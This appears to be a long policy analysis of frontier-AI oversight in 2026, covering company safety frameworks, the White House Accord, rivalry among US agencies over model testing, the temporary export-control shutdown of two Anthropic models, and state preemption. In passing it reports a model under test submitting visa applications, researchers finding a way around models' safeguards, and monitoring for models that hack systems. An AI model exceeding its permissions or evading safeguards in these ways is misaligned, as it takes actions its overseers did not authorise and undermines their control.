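Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause by either of two developers gives both of them extra safety that each values at 3. A developer that pauses loses 2 if its rival also pauses. If the rival carries on, the developer that pauses loses 10 and the rival gains customers worth 8. If both pause, each ends up with 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. If only one pauses, it ends up with 3 − 10 = −7 and its rival with 3 + 8 = 11. Each developer does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so neither pauses and both get 0. A rule requiring both to pause would give each 4.

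Anthropic admitted that no such situation had yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the change "massive" and said that a company which had meant to pause only if others did could have written that from the start. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including for this reason, so the old pledge was weaker than many readers thought. Every other promise in these frameworks has the same weakness.

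### What outsiders may see

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. It removes sensitive details before publication, such as information about its training methods and the organisations it works with.

Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review of these reports and approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. Once a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic plans to have at least one "disinterested" outside expert review its reports. The trust does limit the company's choice of reviewer, but it is part of the company's own governance.

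Outsiders get less access to monitoring. Anthropic intends to collect logs of every critical activity in its AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles. It will then describe noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports. A developer could choose to keep the logs internal and release a summary either to hide its failures or just to protect its customers' data.

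Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sees the same weakness in OpenAI's proposals for a federal law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), she notes that a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to leave out to protect security or trade secrets. The yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed the framework, but not whether the report was complete. She proposes that the developer file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator, who could settle disputes over redactions.

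### What developers offered in 2026

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the date of Executive Order 14409. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). The blueprint went beyond the order's voluntary tests. It called on Congress to make CAISI a permanent institution and, once the centre had enough skill and capacity, to require an evaluation of the most capable models before release. Developers would also hire an independent auditor each year, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and face liability for severe harm. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

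Under the blueprint, the government, through CAISI, could test a model and recommend changes but not "approve or block" its release, which would remain the developer's decision. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan calls this arrangement a "government red team wired to a disclosure requirement", a red team being a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. She argues that publicity and liability may be enough for most risks but cannot undo a catastrophe. She is also concerned about the deadline. If CAISI can test two models in the time allowed and five developers each submit one, three models could go on sale untested. The safeguard would therefore be weakest when CAISI had the most models to test. Khan suggests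 a short extension instead of automatic permission when the deadline passes. She accepts that the blueprint avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public, and she considers that a legitimate aim.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator that certifies aircraft. Khan contrasts the two proposals. Under Anthropic's, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests, so Anthropic was offering to give up final control over release, the most valuable function it holds.

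The companies made further offers in September. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These outside evaluators work within the developer instead of receiving a finished model to test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

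Embedded evaluators could see some of what developers have kept to themselves, such as how a model behaves during training and how staff respond to warnings. A secretive company would therefore give up more by offering this access than by offering a year-end audit. But the offer is still voluntary, and the company still decides whether to release the model. The evaluators' usefulness will depend on whether they can publish findings the developer dislikes.

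### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and its core is four "layers of controls and audits". The table combines the clauses in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) with the dates from the 3 December meeting, which CNA reported.

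| Clause | What each company promised | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats; stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
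| Internal team | Give a team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls, receive reports from the team and the auditor, and make sure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

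None of the four clauses limits a company's power to dismiss the auditor it chooses and pays. An auditor that wrote a harsh report might therefore lose the contract, although the board committee could object if its members were truly independent.

The clauses also don't define "independent", grant a right to see logs or unreleased models, require publication of the auditor's findings, or delay a release after a bad report. The auditor's task is unclear too. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A system designed to check 1% of a company's agents' sessions for signs of hacking would meet that standard by checking 1%, even if 1% is far too little. The White House's statement on the December meeting mentions an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which sounds like a broader job.

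Minimum standards could solve part of this problem by defining how much monitoring is enough. But the signatories are to meet among themselves to set standards and best practices, so the companies will have a large part in writing the standards that their own auditors apply.

The Accord has no outside enforcer, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). AP reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' progress. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still called the Accord nonbinding after the December meeting.

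The government can nevertheless put informal pressure on the signatories. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force took its first "action" in October, after a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. That report is due by about 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline, so the officials writing it will know whether the companies have missed any deadlines.

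### How companies influence the rules

Developers can also shape oversight by influencing what governments ask of them. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning companies' influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. The experts mainly feared that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

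The study records what experts thought in 2024, when the political debate about AI was very different, and it does not measure how often companies changed a policy. But it identifies routes of influence that are visible in 2026. OpenAI's blueprint is an attempt to set the agenda. It would also have CAISI work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI development) and rely on measurements the companies supply. Khan thinks this would give developers more lasting influence than the wording of the law, because whoever defines the measurement decides in practice what counts as dangerous.

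The executive order of June 2026 is a more direct example. An earlier draft, published by Politico, would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but the final order allowed at most 30. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the consultant Craig McDonogh attributes a delay in signing the earlier version to opposition from industry, including the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks. The reduction is documented, but the explanation for it is one consultant's account. Officials may also have decided that 90 days was impractical when companies release new models every few months.

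*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that companies selling AI to the government were proposing safety measures in August partly to keep their federal contracts. A company with that motive would want measures strong enough to satisfy its government customers, but those measures might not protect the public.

### Why did the companies make these offers?

The incidents of 2026 are the most obvious explanation, but they can explain only when companies made their offers. The Accord's clause about hacking addresses events like July's attack on Hugging Face, and the offer of embedded evaluators also followed that attack. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's proposal for government approval appeared earlier, in June, and may have been prompted by an earlier shock, Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. In May the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the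 risks of AI, called the model a "wakeup call" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). These shocks do not explain why OpenAI offered evaluation and kept approval, or why developers still controlled releases under the Accord after the attack.

Another explanation is that no public body is ready to do the work. Trump argued that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. CAISI's small budget supports his point, and OpenAI has asked for the centre to receive more money, the power to hire quickly and access to classified computers. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, ten times the present one. Khan, however, doubts that the shortage of public expertise justifies a large private auditing industry. She argues that government staff could assess all the frontier developers directly, since there are only about five, and might start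 sooner.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could not block a release even after it had gained "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". The centre's current weakness can therefore explain the blueprint's gradual timetable, but not why OpenAI would keep approval permanently.

Critics worry that the companies' offers will help keep public bodies weak. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked AP what role government testing has left if developers are also encouraged to set up internal evaluation and hire outside evaluators. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, said that letting developers police their own models weakens independent checks, and that officials should explain such important decisions in public. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only strong liability, regulation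 and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

The companies answer that self-regulation is a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the Accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and the signatories accepted in its text that it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law. OpenAI can also point out that it asked for a stronger CAISSI. That request is a fair reply to the claim that developers want no government tester, but it does not answer Koepke's question, because a well-funded tester without the power to stop a release would suit OpenAI very well.

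Self-interest is consistent with most of this pattern. Developers have offered others the functions that bring developers credit, such as evaluation and audit, and most have kept control of release, which affects their income. Legal risk also gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to want favourable audits. Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reported, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack.

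Anthropic's proposal to let the government block releases is harder to explain, since the company would give up the most important oversight function. One possible explanation comes from the earlier example with two developers, where a company that would lose by pausing alone can gain from a rule that makes everyone pause. Anthropic makes much the same point in its policy, which recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough. A company would support such a rule whether it sincerely feared catastrophe or mainly feared its rivals.

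Anthropic could also support government approval without expecting to need it soon. The executive order expressly avoided licensing, and in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Anthropic's motives will be easier to judge if an American agency gains the power to block a release and one of the company's own models is among the first to fail the test.

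## Why do national agencies compete to test frontier models?

In 2026 at least four parts of the American government tried to gain or keep a role in testing frontier models: the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. Testing is attractive to an agency because it brings early access to the most capable models and regular contact with their developers, and under the American rules the developer still decides on release. Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from anonymous officials and industry sources, who had reasons to make their own side look better.

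### The civilian tester

President Biden created CAISI by executive order in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025 and dropped the word "safety". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less unchanged. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reported that the centre would be industry's main point of contact in the government, lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security, and coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The department's list of these duties did not specify who would lead classified evaluations.

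AP puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, puts it at less than $15 million, with a staff of roughly 30. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Congress appropriates $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, adds $5 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, which is more than five times the higher budget figure.

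CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April 2026. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. It appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Transformer reports instead that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Fall left after three months, according to CyberScoop's *CAISI*.

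### The dispute in May

Anthropic said in April that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. This alarmed officials who had paid little attention to model testing, and several of them wanted to control that testing.

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test new models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements, so the centre now had access to the leading American developers. By the following Monday the link to the announcement led to an error message, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*.

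Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cites a source who said that CAISI's staff had to take the page down and received no explanation. Gold's sources later said the page came down because the White House thought the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Both accounts may be true if the reason reached the centre's leaders but not its staff.

The office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the spy agencies, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima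 and Tiku, quoted a person who called the struggle a "knife fight".

Advisers close to the technology industry did not want either plan to become too demanding. The most prominent, David Sacks, had left his White House post in March but still advised the president. When Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process like the one for new drugs, Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, quickly played the idea down. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". None of the officials fighting over who would test models would publicly defend a power to approve them.

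Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, links the cancellation to concerns that Sacks had reportedly raised.

### What the order gave each agency

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It assigns the classified testing process and the voluntary review of up to 30 days to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. They must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. But the commerce secretary is not among the officials the order lists for the NSA director to consult when deciding whether a particular model is a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention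 CAISI.

The Treasury also received the job of setting up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

Accounts differ on how much the order changed between May and June. The Next Web wrote that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required reports from developers. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. BGR compared the versions and found only one notable change besides the shorter review period, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14 days. The draft named the director of NIST, while the final order names the commerce secretary acting through that director. BGR would hardly have missed the removal of a formal mandate for CAISI, so The Next Web was probably describing another version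 or was mistaken.

The shorter review mattered to developers but barely changed how the agencies divided the work. The change to Commerce's role gave Lutnick a formal place in the process but gave his testing centre no work.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order's use of a classified standard. She acknowledges that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and outside researchers cannot learn where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

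The dispute continued the week after the signing, when Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

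Sources disagree about how isolated CAISI became. The Journal's sources said it was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, but Gold's sources said it could not attend interagency meetings either. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington in mid-June, so any such ban was either incomplete or came later.

### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June the Commerce Department stopped the distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using a legal power that the executive order had not changed. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reconstructs the events. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent. About a day later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign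 person", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

Some accounts, including Gold's, wrongly place the export controls before the executive order, but Lutnick's letter came ten days after it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published four days after the letter, also places the ban after the order and before the order's testing process could have begun. The administration promised a voluntary process with no licensing, then required a licence before that process existed, so it did not write the order to replace emergency measures.

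The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis for the point that no software leaves the country when a foreigner types a question into a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter also gave no specific details of the security concern. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. The decision came out of a contest among people with access to the president. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

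Two days before the letter, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block models that failed a test. It nevertheless called the action overblown and said it had no basis in technical facts. These positions are compatible, because the company had offered to accept a test with known rules, and Lutnick's letter included neither a test nor known rules. Accepting an unwelcome result from the kind of test it had proposed would have been a better sign of Anthropic's sincerity.

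Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the episode raised Lutnick's standing in the White House, where some had regarded him as a liability. It also caused trouble between the two winners of the June order. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had responded too slowly.

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Three weeks earlier, the president had put the head of that same agency in charge of deciding which models were dangerous enough to need a review.

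The White House handled OpenAI more quietly. It asked the company to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to government-approved partners, and OpenAI objected that this could not continue. After negotiations, OpenAI released the model widely. The White House then said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

### The White House takes charge

By late August the NSA was asking for much more. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it was talking to developers to gain "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He named no company that had let the agency see an unreleased model. The White House had exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, from the testing programme.

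The NSA wants to use these models as well as test them. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a task force that the NSA shares with Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to run companies' models on the most secret networks. The same general leads both organisations. The NSA was due to begin a reorganisation in October that would create a mission centre for AI, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

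A customer can make a good tester because it has a reason to find faults in what it buys. But the NSA's work includes attacking foreign networks, so a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers may be both a danger to the public and an asset to the agency. As an evaluator, it might want developers to keep such a model from the public but not to remove the capability. The agency's legal and policy rules require people to check how it uses AI, but they govern its operations and do not settle this conflict.

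CAISI moved closer to the White House. In autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to have three of its senior officials report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By 8 November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told AP. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money and attention.

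On 4 October, Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Counted from that date, the deadline is 12 February 2027. The force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber, biological and control risks. Clayton and Cairncross lead its work on the White House Accord.

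Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior research official and a vice chair of the force, is to build a system through which developers warn the government about hacks, breaches and other problems. Earlier in the year he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar on social media, so Anthropic will report incidents through a system built by one of its most hostile critics in government. The force's leaders told developers that they would not tolerate late notice or a failure to take responsibility. They did not discuss new rules at the first meeting.

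The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October, which it announced on 5 November. The National Law Review (2026) explains that the group will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities and deal with the Super Intelligence Force on the department's behalf. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation, seek charges or settle a case. They do not appear to need its permission, but notifying it may slow cases down, and the task force gives companies' lawyers another office to approach.

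### The arguments and the interests

Supporters of CAISI cite the industry's trust in it and the skill of its staff. Companies already had agreements with the centre, and much of the industry saw it as the natural place for testing. Some officials told Gold that no other agency had the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that only a government can adequately check whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

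These arguments also suit the people who make them. Commerce remains the industry's main contact, and developers get a tester that has no military mission and can't block a release. In June, OpenAI both lobbied for CAISI and proposed a law that would never let the centre stop a release. The companies' praise is therefore weak evidence that CAISI is the best tester, though it does support the claim that they would cooperate with it willingly.

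The security officials' case depends on classified knowledge. An agency that breaks into networks knows which attacks work and which its adversaries already have, and it cannot put that knowledge into a public test. The cyber director's office gained influence from this argument, and the NSA gained early access to tools it wanted for its own operations.

Classified knowledge is a good reason to give the NSA part of the work, but a weaker reason to push CAISI aside. The NSA already worked with CAISI, and the centre's 2025 mandate included developing tests with the intelligence agencies. The two could have divided the evaluations by level of secrecy. Officials first said the ban on publishing would last while agencies put the order into effect. The agencies finalised the testing framework in August, but AP found in November that the centre had still not resumed publishing.

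Technical skill does not explain why CISA and the Treasury are also in charge. According to the Brennan Center, CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI risks. The Treasury does know how an attack could harm banks, and Bessent had the trust of business leaders. That may be enough to run the clearinghouse, but it is much less useful for deciding how to measure a model's hacking ability.

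The table compares seven moves with the predictions of three theories. "Autonomy" includes Carpenter's idea that agencies protect a reputation for something nobody else offers.

| Move in 2026 | Autonomy | Fear of blame | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyber director's office proposes a centre under the intelligence director | Predicted | No clear prediction | Partly predicted, for classified cyber tests |
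| Officials stop CAISI from publishing | Predicted, as a way to weaken a rival's reputation | Predicted, since nobody must answer for a secret finding | Not predicted |
| Commerce uses export controls on Anthropic | Predicted, since it could act without its rivals | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| The White House denies having approved OpenAI's release | No clear prediction | Predicted | No clear prediction |
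| The NSA asks for all models | Predicted | Consistent, since access brings no duty to approve | Partly predicted |
| Lutnick invites two White House officials to help run CAISI | Not predicted | Consistent, since it shares responsibility | Partly predicted |
| The Treasury becomes a joint leader of model testing | Not predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |

The export controls are the hardest case for the theory of blame avoidance to explain. Lutnick took on the function that exposes its holder to the most blame, though no law required him to. One explanation is that inaction had become riskier for him than action, because a large company had warned the treasury secretary about a flaw and officials who did nothing would have had to explain themselves after an attack. The form of the order also offered some protection, since Commerce demanded a licence only for foreigners and Anthropic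 decided to shut the models down for Americans too.

But this explanation assumes that Lutnick's letter was his own choice. If Transformer is right that the decision came from a wider contest around the president, the letter shows what the White House wanted and is weak evidence of what Commerce preferred.

Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross is the clearest problem for the theory of autonomy. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had asked them around April to manage CAISI jointly with him. James Q. Wilson advised managers to be wary of joint ventures, but Lutnick offered two rivals a share in one of his own units. He may have wanted help with a subject he did not know well. He may also have expected to lose the centre altogether after the White House intervened over Burns, and preferred to keep a share of it. The official who described the offer had a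 reason to show Commerce as cooperative, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

The Treasury's role fits none of the theories, because testing AI models is far from its main work, carries risk and requires skills the department lacks. Bessent himself seems to be a better explanation. He was the official whom Jassy contacted, Wiles listened to him, and business leaders trusted him more than they trusted the Pentagon. Theories of how agencies behave do little to explain a minister's skill at gaining influence, and a successor with other interests might give the role up.

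The agencies have cooperated when their jobs did not overlap. In December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the cyber director's office issued a joint statement on how AI might affect encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Each had an established role in protecting networks, and none was likely to lose work by signing. This fits Busuioc's study of European police and border guards, in which national authorities helped the EU agency that did not threaten to replace them.

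### How Britain and China divide the work

The UK AISI also tests models and cannot approve or block them, but it has not had to fight for its position in the same way. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AP reports eight times the funding, but it uses a lower estimate of CAISI's budget ($10 million rather than $15 million), so both reports imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

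The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, and contributes to other regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director. Britain has therefore brought people with classified knowledge into a civilian institute, whereas some American officials wanted to move testing away from a civilian institute.

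British testing has also had more visible results. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The comparison slightly favours the UK AISI, because the companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. CAISI is also under orders not to publish, so it cannot correct that impression.

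The UK AISI's lack of approval power probably helps it stay on good terms with other departments and developers. It takes no decisions away from other departments, and developers know that an unwelcome result will not stop a sale. But without that power, it depends on developers' goodwill for access. The most important frontier developers are American, so a British institute could not easily compel access by law.

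China has put its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, in charge of approving generative AI services. Seven bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued the Interim Measures for these services, and the measures took effect in August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, a requirement that in practice works much like a licence. The industry ministry promotes the sector and helps set technical standards, the science ministry deals with research and its ethics, and the police handle crime.

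The Cyberspace Administration accepted the approval role that American officials kept disowning, probably because of its earlier work. It already controlled online content, so approving chatbots extended its main task. It would probably also face more blame for letting a forbidden political statement through than for delaying a product. Its assessments have therefore concentrated on what a service says to the public, and the 2023 measures exclude systems used only inside a company. The regulator can block a chatbot because of its answers, but this gives it little reason to develop tests of whether a model can hack into a power station.

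### What each arrangement gained and lost

The centre that existed before May 2026 gave the United States a small group of skilled testers whom companies were willing to work with. It could publish its findings for outsiders to check. But no company or agency had to act on its results, and White House staff could remove its director or delete its announcements without changing a law.

Testing under the June order gained classified knowledge and the attention of powerful officials, but its findings are no longer public and it may lose some of the companies' trust. The Journal reported that developers could change their release plans if they expect security officials to judge a model risky. More offices are also involved, so a developer with a dangerous model might now deal with the NSA, CISA, the Treasury, CAISSI, the cyber director's office and the Super Intelligence Force. This gives the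 government several chances to notice a problem, which is the benefit Landau saw in duplication. But his argument holds only if each body can warn of a danger by itself, and CAISSI, which has the most experience testing models, no longer publishes.

Direct reporting to the White House could shorten the time between a worrying test result and a decision. It also lets the officials who make the decision influence the test. This would have mattered in June, when people around the president disagreed about Anthropic for reasons that had little to do with the model's behaviour.

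Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review AI security, with emergency powers, its own funding and safeguards against capture by industry. Critics of such agencies worry that companies or politicians would control them. Rasser answers that the June episode already had this problem, because one company's unverified claim about a competitor led to a worldwide shutdown. His argument is strongest on procedure, since an agency with published rules would have had to check Amazon's claim before acting, and Anthropic would have known how to challenge the result. It is less clear that a statute would keep the president's advisers out of a decision this important.

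Congress is considering a smaller change. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's present duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House budget rule currently allows, Transformer reports. It also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers would go further and put it in the Energy, State or War Department, because Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth. The act would make it harder for a White House official to sideline the centre with a phone call, but it would not require the NSA to share its classified results with the centre, or require anyone to delay a release because of the centre's findings.

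## What happens when two levels of government claim the same companies?

The president can settle a dispute between the NSA and the Commerce Department because both work for him, but he has no such power over California. American states write their own laws and elect their own attorneys general, and three of them have passed laws on frontier developers that federal officials also consider theirs to oversee. The European Union has a related difficulty because the Commission shares the supervision of AI with 27 national governments.

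### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airline fares. Courts can also find that a federal law implies preemption, for instance when a company cannot obey both laws or when federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave states no room to regulate.

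Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, so states may require more, while the airline law is a ceiling, so they may not add to it.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models that would override state rules, so California's SB 53 applies in full. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California may instead accept a report made under federal rules that are at least as strict. SB 53 also bars Californian cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Many state officials oppose Congress placing a similar restriction on states.

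New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and puts a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. From that date, a developer that discovers a serious failure will have two deadlines to meet and two agencies to notify. The added burden is small because the developer can meet both deadlines by obeying the shorter one, but contradictory rules would be much more burdensome.

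### Preemption without Congress

The federal campaign against state AI laws began with a defeat on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) traces this demand through to the bills of 2026.

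Executive Order 14365 followed on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can direct federal lawyers and some federal money, but it does not override a state statute.

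The federal government apparently made its first attempt to strike down a state AI law after the order in April 2026, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over a Colorado law that required developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between racial groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.

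That argument does not depend on preemption, and it would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. Federal pressure may have contributed, but legislators were already trying to amend and delay the law when xAI sued, so its replacement is weak evidence that the task force works.

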